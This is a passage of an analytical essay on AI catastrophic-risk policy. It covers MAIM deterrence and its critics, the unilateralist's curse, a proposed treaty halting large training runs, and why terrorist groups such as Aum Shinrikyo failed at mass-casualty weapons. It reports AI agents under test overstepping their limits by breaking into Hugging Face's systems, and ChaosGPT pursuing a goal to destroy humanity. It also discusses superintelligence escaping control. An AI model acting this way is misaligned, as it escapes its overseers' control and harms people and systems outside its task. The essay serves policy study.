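Several critics doubt that MAIM would work even between ordinary governments. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan assumes. The most systematic critique, *Refining MAIM* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The deterring state must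 also be able and willing to carry out its threat, the threatened harm must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival must respond to incentives.

MIRI considers the red line the plan's biggest weakness. A government could approach superintelligence by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none would justify an attack. AI abilities also advance together, so a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

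Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does draw a red line, at a large fleet of AIs engineering the next generation with full autonomy. They say that under most projections such a process would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They also say that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

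That comparison helps them less than it seems to, because everybody notices a national blackout, while research can become automated gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, wrote in October that the early stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at full autonomy, so this does not cross it. But an intelligence agency would still have to decide, from outside the laboratory, how much human involvement separates assisted research from the forbidden kind.

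### What sabotage can achieve

Even a well-timed attack might only slow a project down. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected about 11% of those it could have reached. Developers can restore a model from an earlier copy and spread their work over several sites. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. Such exercises mostly reflect what the participants find plausible, so they are weak evidence about real operations.

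Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization. They point out that a government loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is sabotaged. Suppose dominance is worth 10,000 to the government and sabotage cuts its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1. Its expected gain from carrying on is still 1,000, and if it loses as much by obeying as by being sabotaged, it may as well try. Denial then cannot dissuade the government, just as it cannot dissuade the attacker who loses nothing by trying.

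Unlike other actors, a state has things to lose besides its AI project, and the upper steps of the ladder threaten them. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on attacks beyond the AI project, which makes it deterrence by punishment and much more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that milder pressure is still useful. A rival that continued would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose less risky research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused inspections. They also doubt that a state would continue whatever the consequences once it expected such a response. This is reasonable, but it makes MAIM more a way to slow and shape a race than a reliable way to prevent one.

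The saboteur also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy to show that vague threats can deter. If the policy protects the power grid, it may also protect data centres, which would make the threat of sabotage harder to believe. Physical attacks would be harder still. Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searches the other's research for signs of danger and easily misreads them.

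Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation would at least give them options short of war. They are right that critics should compare MAIM with the alternatives and not with a calm world. Critics have since proposed some alternatives. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one side could seize control. He would have the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improves its intelligence, keeps up in AI and makes its society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience for stability,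 and want the United States to be able to counter new AI-enabled weapons whatever course the technology takes. Both proposals depend on change being slow enough for defences to keep up. If a recursion could produce a decisive lead within months, a pledge of restraint would look much less attractive to the side that was behind.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the deterrence argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming an American lead. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The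 chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a plan can be more likely to fail than to work even when each step is plausible.

### When the state is the unreliable party

This applies to governments that are attentive and want to survive. States that resemble the actors the paper would exclude are harder cases.

A leader may not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This makes preventive war less likely, because few leaders will start a war over something they think imaginary. But it also weakens MAIM, because a leader who sees no threat in a project will not expect anyone to attack it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that MAIM works only if the main players already believe in it, and that there is always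 "someone who doesn't get the word". Past experience can also mislead leaders. Delaney mentions that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might take a real one for a bluff. In each case the government values its survival as much as any other but greatly underestimates the chance of sabotage, like the attacker who wrongly thinks nobody will catch him. Better communication, which MAIM's defenders recommend, could help.

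Factions are harder to deter, because a threat against a country may not move the people making the decision. Suppose a security chief or the head of a state AI project could use a powerful system to take over the government. They would get the whole gain, while the country at large would bear most of the damage from foreign sabotage. They might also accept a risk that no secure head of state would take if they expected a rival faction to imprison or execute them should it win. Delaney treats the United States and China as unified actors for simplicity, but acknowledges that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. He expects Washington to take more control if China attacks. That would give foreign governments a single party to threaten, but it would also concentrate power.

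Deterrence may also fail against a regime that expects to fall. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. This is another example of Schelling's trapped lion. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that automated nuclear launch decisions may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The problem is particularly awkward for MAIM because the theory relies on fear of subjugation to make states willing to sabotage a leader. A weak government therefore has more reason to strike early and hard if it fully believes the theory.

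Restricting dangerous capabilities to states would therefore not restrict them to deterrable actors. There is also no obvious remedy when a government can no longer be deterred. Police can take materials away from a cult, but nobody can safely do the same to a nuclear power whose leadership has become reckless or desperate.

### Do the two halves fit together?

The paper's measures for deterring states and for denying everyone else overlap most in the monitoring of chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that enforceable agreements between states depend on verification, and Hendrycks and Khoja list ways to verify the location of chips and to inspect data centres. Records from these checks would also help keep chips from smugglers. MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, partly because those are easier to monitor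 than research.

The paper's two halves fit together less well on secrecy and security. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, and they say lax laboratory security is one of the conditions that make sabotage possible. Delaney infers that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want laboratories to reach security level 5, the top of a scale used for AI companies, because rivals need to see what the laboratories are doing and to have an option short of bombing. Yet the paper's other half calls for information security to keep models from being stolen.

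*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the AI security field should do, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The item they scored as most important was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. If Washington follows that advice, it will be trying to deter the acts that MAIM depends on.

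The two aims conflict only in part. Level 5 is meant to stop the most determined operations of the most capable states, so a laboratory below that level could in principle keep out criminal gangs while remaining open to a major intelligence service. Theft is the weak point in this compromise. A comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay describes stealing a model as arguably a form of maiming, since it narrows the gap between rivals. That may be true of the balance between states, but theft sets back nonproliferation. Sabotage removes a dangerous model, while theft creates another copy that is only as secure as the thief chooses to make it.

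Sabotage could also change where states build AI. Delaney notes that a country determined to race could prepare hardened sites or spread its training over many locations. Each additional site or person with access is another possible source of a leak, so trying to restrain governments this way might make it harder to keep capabilities from everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to become less effective in any case, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary for work beyond the present frontier. That would weaken deterrence, because states would have fewer obvious targets to threaten, and also denial, because smaller groups would need fewer chips.

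A non-state actor could exploit the deterrence regime. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever the saboteur is. But the victim still has to decide whom to blame. If a terrorist group, even one without advanced AI, damaged a data centre during a crisis, a government that already expected its rival to attack might well retaliate against that rival. Rendall and colleagues warn that deception by third parties could add to the risk of miscalculation. MAIM would make such deception easier, because it leads governments to expect sabotage by rivals.

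The last difficulty is that rivals would have to work together against rogue actors while threatening each other's most valuable projects. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they both backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while their missiles were aimed at each other, since neither gained from more countries getting the bomb. Mazarr sees a similar shared interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, and would include it in the assurances he proposes between Washington and Beijing. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that deterrence leads towards cooperation, because wary states accept limits only when they can detect and stop cheating.

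So far this remains a hope. Writing in June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an American–Chinese agreement on AI arms control. The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks the race is closer to a game of chicken than to the stable deterrence of the Cold War. Cold War negotiators also had an easier task, because inspectors can count missiles and weigh plutonium, whereas a thief can copy a model's file and leave the original in place.

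Little research has examined how MAIM would affect misuse by smaller groups. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the question in a footnote and leave it to future research. Their one example is that MAIM might concentrate power until a small group could use AI to take over. That group would most likely come from inside a government or an AI company and would already have the access that nonproliferation is meant to deny outsiders.

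## Careless actors

If an AI system might escape its developers' control, a well-meaning company that builds or releases it too hastily could do as much damage as a terrorist. Deterrence and nonproliferation, however, both treat powerful AI much like a weapon, dangerous mainly because of who holds it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why control might fail. Engineers train a modern AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can yet read the system's goals from those numbers or confidently predict how it will act in unfamiliar situations. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might permanently disempower humanity, perhaps to stop people from building a competitor.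 The four authors work at MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2025 book written with Nate Soares that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

Many researchers are less certain. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are opinions that nobody can check against past cases. But even a 1% chance that a project kills all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, whereas Righetti's estimate for engineered epidemics with AI help was 14,000 a year. To match that figure, the project's chance of killing everyone would have to be about one in 570,000. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower should worry more about terrorists.

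### Punishing a disaster nobody expects

The reckless actor in the earlier table was sure of gaining 100 and estimated a 0.01 chance of a ruinous accident costing 1,000. Suppose a government adds a penalty of 5,000 for causing the accident. The actor multiplies the penalty by the same 0.01, so the expected loss rises only from 10 to 60, and the project goes ahead. The penalty would have to exceed 9,000 to stop it, but no company can pay more than it owns, and no court would be left to impose a penalty if the accident killed everyone.

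Punishing the careless act works better. If the law requires safeguards, and the actor sees a 0.5 chance that inspectors will notice missing ones, a fine of 500 costs 250 in expectation. That is enough to deter the actor, even if they still think an accident is very unlikely.

Some developers may judge the risk accurately and go ahead anyway. A company that succeeds stands to make huge profits, as MIRI points out, but would never have to pay for the damage if its system killed everyone. A developer may also expect a rival to build the system regardless. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 20% whoever builds the system, and the chance that someone else will build it at 90%. The risk is then 18% if the developer abstains and 20% if it goes ahead, so its own decision adds only 2 percentage points. Every developer can reason this way, so people who all fear the outcome may still race to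 build the system. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given this kind of reason for taking part.

War could add to the haste. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that armies short of time and resources may deploy AI they cannot fully control, and that fragile states may use it in place of officials and analysts they lack. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis. Soldiers also have good reason to want predictable weapons.

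In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody at OpenAI had intended this. California sued OpenAI in November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state wants an injunction and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The injunction could matter more, because it would restrict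 what OpenAI does next whether or not the company expects a disaster. But courts can intervene this way only if small failures happen before a large one.

### The unilateralist's curse

Better incentives would not entirely solve the problem. Even if every actor cared only about the common good and judged the risks without bias, one of them would probably still go too far. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several people can each take a step alone, and each relies on their own judgement, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. In 1859, for example, many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, who reportedly thought a few "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

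The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

In the model, an act has a true value V, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each of N actors estimates it with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Let p be the chance that one actor wrongly sees a harmful act as beneficial. Then

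**P(at least one goes ahead) = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor goes ahead only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%, and with twenty actors it is 97%. The table also shows more harmful acts, with the same spread of errors.

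| True value of the act | One actor | Five actors | Twenty actors | A thousand actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | almost 100% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% | almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 74% |

This is the formula used earlier for attackers, with the chance of an honest mistake in place of the chance of a successful attack. With five well-meaning actors considering a moderately bad idea, the probability that at least one acts is almost the same as the 63% calculated for a million people who each have a one in a million chance of attacking. In the model, actors are less likely to carry out more harmful acts because it takes a bigger error to mistake those acts for good ones. This offers little reassurance about AI, where the most harmful outcomes may also be the hardest to estimate.

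The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all the actors made exactly the same error, the chance that at least one of them would carry out an act worth −1 would stay at 16% however many there were. If half the variance in each actor's error came from a shared source, the chance would be about 41% for five actors and 65% for twenty. AI developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are probably correlated to some degree. Correlation lowers the chance that someone acts, but it also means that when one actor is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too, which leaves fewer to object.

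The model also assumes that errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. If everyone tended to overestimate the act's value by half a unit, one actor would go wrong 31% of the time, and at least one of five 84% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention that this could happen when some people lack the ability to act only because they earlier judged the act a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. Similarly, people who think advanced AI is too dangerous are less likely to found companies that build it, so those in a position to decide may be unusually optimistic.

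Finally, each actor must be able to go ahead without the others' consent, and one actor must be enough to bring about the outcome. Publishing an AI model's parameters fits this condition very well, since a single release makes the model available to everyone and nobody can recall the copies. Building a frontier model fits it less well, because only a few organizations can afford the hardware.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share information, defer to a law or a vote, or require a higher estimate of the act's value before acting. In the five-actor example, a majority vote would cut the group's error rate from 58% to 3%. Requiring a higher estimate works even if the actors never communicate. With four actors, and under further assumptions about how good such acts usually are, each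 should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1 instead of above zero. For an act worth −1, that cuts the chance that someone goes ahead from 50% to 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as if it affected all actors alike.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with his access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Much scientific and social progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this as evidence that acting alone is usually beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that the curse may have offset excessive pressure to conform in the past.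 The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, but it has less force for an act that could kill everyone, because societies could tolerate failed mavericks only when they survived the failures.

### Setting an AI loose on purpose

Some people would release a dangerous AI deliberately. In April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model plan and carry out tasks on its own, told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the agent, ChaosGPT, searched the web for destructive weapons and tried unsuccessfully to recruit another AI agent. It had no effect beyond two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

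ChaosGPT was harmless because the model was weak. Its user had given it the worst goals they could think of and set it to run indefinitely. If the model had been capable enough, the outcome would have been the same whether the user meant it as a joke, an experiment or a sincere attempt. A prankster who expects nothing to happen is a reckless actor, and the threat of prosecution for running such an agent might deter them. Someone who sincerely wants humanity gone belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and an autonomous AI could give them the skill and patience that Amodei thinks most disturbed loners lack.

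### An enforced halt

If careless, mischievous and malicious people could all cause the same disaster, one answer is to stop anyone from building the system. In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, limit the computing power anyone may use for training, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes a milder arrangement that keeps the chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He does not deny that this involves force, but distinguishes lawful force, which people can foresee and avoid, from violence by individuals.

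Scher and colleagues turned the idea into a draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers could use up to 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. These limits are low, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions an estimate that about 30 models had already used more than 10^25 operations by 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty allows exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

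Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at their full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. A developer who stayed just under the limit therefore couldn't train a banned model quickly.

Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored run. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, since the more pessimistic party decides. In the model, a run with a true value of +1 would fail to get both approvals 29% of the time. Scher and colleagues accept drawbacks of this kind because they regard too little caution as far more dangerous than too much.

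The treaty would also apply to countries that never sign it. Members could respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project anywhere with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. In emergencies, or if those measures failed, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. They would have to explain each attack publicly and stop once the danger had passed. MAIM relies on similar threats, but this treaty would set the threshold much earlier, as MIRI recommended.

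Drawing the line early also helps deter people who do not believe in the danger. A government that dismisses the idea of losing control of an AI may still take the threat of sanctions seriously. Scher and colleagues want force available as a last resort so that deterrence works even on those who wrongly expect superintelligence to be beneficial.

However, the enforcement clause is itself open to the unilateralist's curse. The draft would let a single member attack if it has credible evidence, and the council of leading members would review the action for compliance. If ten governments were watching an ambiguous data centre, the most alarmed could bomb it even if the other nine thought it harmless. Requiring approval in advance would reduce this risk but would also give each council member the power to protect a cheat.

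### Can a halt hold?

A halt would be hard to verify, because AI research can take place on ordinary computers. Supporters reply that the hardware for frontier training is hard to hide. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argues in Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* that satellites can easily spot data centres that use as much power as small cities. Scher and colleagues would add inspections at 24 hours' notice and asylum for whistleblowers.

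This is a fairly good answer for large data centres but a weaker one for research. Because better methods reduce the computing power needed for training, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and the draft's commentary acknowledges that a few researchers with common hardware could pursue a different approach unnoticed.

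This gap becomes more serious as training requires less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, a 243-fold reduction. That is below the monitoring threshold, and 16 H100s could do the training in three days. A December 2025 MIRI post argued that the cost of catching up with existing abilities might fall even faster, by as much as 60-fold a year. The treaty would let officials lower the limits quickly, but eventually they would be policing home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore think the research ban is necessary, although they say such bans are normally a bad idea. The rest of the treaty would then depend on the ban, which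 is the hardest part to verify.

Some states may not share the fear. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. MIRI adds that researchers might move to countries outside the treaty and that some members might secretly send work there. The treaty would offer countries that join access to supervised computing power, and deny chips and trade to those that stay out. It would also bar members' citizens from assisting banned research anywhere in the world.

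MIRI's examples of such pressure are North Korea and Iran. Sanctions and sabotage have made nuclear programmes costly for both, but North Korea built the bomb anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also acquired nuclear weapons. Many people still count that treaty as a success, but by MIRI's own reasoning, a single failure with superintelligence could be fatal. MIRI's best reply is that the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow and extremely hard to copy. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outside country would find it almost impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

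Using force against a nuclear-armed holdout would be much more dangerous. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky asks people to fear a hypothetical disaster more than a nuclear war that his own proposal might start. Whether it is reasonable to ask this depends on the probabilities. Suppose an airstrike has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills two billion people. That is 100 million expected deaths. If the data centre had a 50% chance of killing all eight billion people, leaving it alone would mean four billion expected deaths. At a 1% chance it would mean 80 million, and the airstrike would be worse. Governments that care equally about human life can therefore disagree about the airstrike because they disagree about this probability.

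The main obstacle to a halt for now is that the leading powers do not want one. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the US nor China was worried enough to agree to it. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and MIRI suggests that a crisis or a near miss might also prompt action. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues propose less demanding steps, such as countries tracking chips domestically and notifying each other of large training runs. But waiting makes a later halt harder to enforce. If costs keep falling threefold a year, a treaty that started three years late would need limits 27 times lower to give the same protection.

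## Why non-state attackers have mostly failed

People have long wanted to kill on a vast scale, and some have had money, scientists and years to prepare, but none has caused a catastrophe. In the years after 11 September 2001, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, but no such attack happened in that time.

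Fear of terrorists with unconventional weapons helped lead the United States to invade Iraq in 2003, in the false belief that Saddam Hussein had such weapons and might give them to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians, far more people than terrorists have ever killed with unconventional weapons.

Many people also have relevant training. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. David Manheim, a risk researcher interviewed for the article, thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism, and his answer is that most people don't want to commit it. The article adds, much as Amodei does, that the few who do rarely have the necessary skill. Sceptics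 also cite a group that had the motive, the money and some of the scientists it needed, and still fell far short of its aims.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive that anyone has uncovered outside a government. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2012 study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former members, some of them on death row, but the head of the biological programme did not take part.

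Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. It grew into a religious movement with about 4,000 members by 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Full-time members gave the cult all their possessions, and followers paid thousands of dollars for rituals such as drinking a vial of Asahara's blood. Estimates of the cult's wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $1.5 billion.

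Aum Shinrikyo also attracted graduates who were bored with ordinary careers. Danzig and colleagues profile the leaders most involved in the weapons work. Hideo Murai was a physicist who had left a research job at a steel company. Seiichi Endo had studied viruses as a graduate student at Kyoto University, Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor.

Aum's violence began with a cover-up in 1988, when a member drowned during a training exercise and the leaders secretly burned his body. A few months later they killed a friend of his who wanted to leave. In November 1989 they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Asahara and 24 followers then stood for parliament in February 1990. The campaign cost about $7 million, and he received 1,783 votes. He had once taught that Aum could save the world,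 but after the election he decided that outsiders were not worth saving and ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison.

That year the cult brewed perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid and sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill. One member slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. In 1993 Aum tried anthrax, again without harming anyone. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Bleek thinks both attempts most likely failed because the cult never had a harmful strain of either bacterium.

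The chemical programme did better. In June 1994 Aum released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges who were hearing a land dispute against it, killing seven people. The cult had also built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but the factory had repeated accidents and never reached mass production. Around the start of 1995 the leaders destroyed their purest sarin because they feared discovery. In March, expecting a police raid, they rushed an attack in which followers released impure sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 13 people, or 14 counting a woman who died of her injuries in 2020, and sent about 6,000 to hospital. According to Transformer, the cult could have killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, if it had spread the sarin as originally planned.

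Asahara wanted to hasten the end of the world, but his two sarin attacks killed about 20 people. Aum was rich and had trained scientists and five years to work, so sceptics can fairly doubt that other groups would do better. Danzig and his co-authors are more worried, because Aum kept returning to these weapons after every failure, switched agents when one did not work and improved its equipment. Nakagawa told them that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. Hiromi Murakami, a researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2001), thought the death toll would have been far higher had Aum been slightly more competent and Japan slightly less lucky. The study compares the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, since most of them are harmless and it is hard to tell in advance which ones are dangerous.

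### Al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and the anthrax letters

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted such weapons too. Before the 2001 attacks, Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who showed him a sketch of a bomb. Bin Laden said he already had the nuclear material for one, which was almost certainly untrue. The sketch was of little use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and no terrorist group has ever obtained enough of either. Al-Qaeda also set up a small laboratory in Afghanistan to work on anthrax, but the American invasion cut the project short.

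Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq used chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The explosions killed people, but the gas apparently did not. The Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, had far greater resources. At its height it ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City, and about 40,000 recruits joined it from around the world. Even so, it produced only crude chlorine weapons and weak mustard gas. Its record is arguably better evidence for the sceptics than Aum's, because the Islamic State controlled territory and had much less need to hide from the police. But it was also at war, and its enemies bombed it for most of that time.

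The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government biodefence researcher, had acted alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training, the bacteria and the secure laboratory that Aum had lacked.

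He still killed about a tenth as many people as Omar Mateen, who shot 49 dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016 and had no specialist training. But some of the anthrax letters told their readers to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. So the low death toll is weak evidence of how much harm a skilled insider could do.

### What stood in their way

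Aum's biologists had read the scientific literature, but they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. Endo was trained to work with viruses, but the cult put him in charge of bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said when he presented the study, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." He thought chemistry was more like following a recipe for someone with the right training. The cult also had difficulty spreading what it had made, and one member recalled that a pump for the anthrax "spouted like a whale".

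A lack of general education was a smaller problem. The planners of five major jihadist attacks between 1993 and 2005, including the 11 September attacks, all had university degrees. Engineering is the most common subject among terrorists who went to university, but studying engineering does not prepare someone to grow bacteria.

Materials matter most for nuclear weapons, because governments guard the few stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. They were a smaller obstacle for the rest of Aum's work. Danzig and his colleagues found that the cult had little trouble getting equipment, supplies or published information. But it avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections for fear that investigators would trace the order. Record-keeping can therefore hinder an attacker even when nobody refuses a sale.

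Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse. A terrorist group can't advertise for a bacteriologist, so it has to choose from the people it already trusts. Danzig and colleagues consider this a dilemma for any such group, because keeping the work among a few leaders protects the secret but excludes the people most able to do it. Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. When the biological attacks failed, Endo blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria, and the cult had no outside expert to ask.

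The longer a project takes, the longer the group has to stay hidden. Danzig and his co-authors suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a conventional bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological one months and a nuclear one years. The Japanese police were remarkably slow to investigate Aum, but the cult dismantled its facilities more than once because it expected a raid. The study found no sign that the risk of punishment weakened Aum's commitment to these weapons. Police pressure worked as denial, by interrupting the work and causing the cult to attack before it was ready.

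Aum also used its talent poorly. Endo owed his high rank largely to his religious standing and fundraising success, and that rank kept his programme going through repeated failures. Tsuchiya, the better chemist, was too junior to have much influence. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and factions quarrelled. Rosenau (2001) argued in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that a paranoid cult given to fantasy is badly suited to sound scientific judgement. If so, the beliefs that lead a group to seek a catastrophe may also make it less able to cause one.

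Conscience was a less reliable obstacle. A few days before the sarin attack, a member assigned to help release botulinum toxin in a subway station left the devices empty. But most of the inner circle went along with mass killing as readily as they had with individual murders. The early crimes bound them together because anyone who left could expose the rest. The leaders also isolated or killed those who objected.

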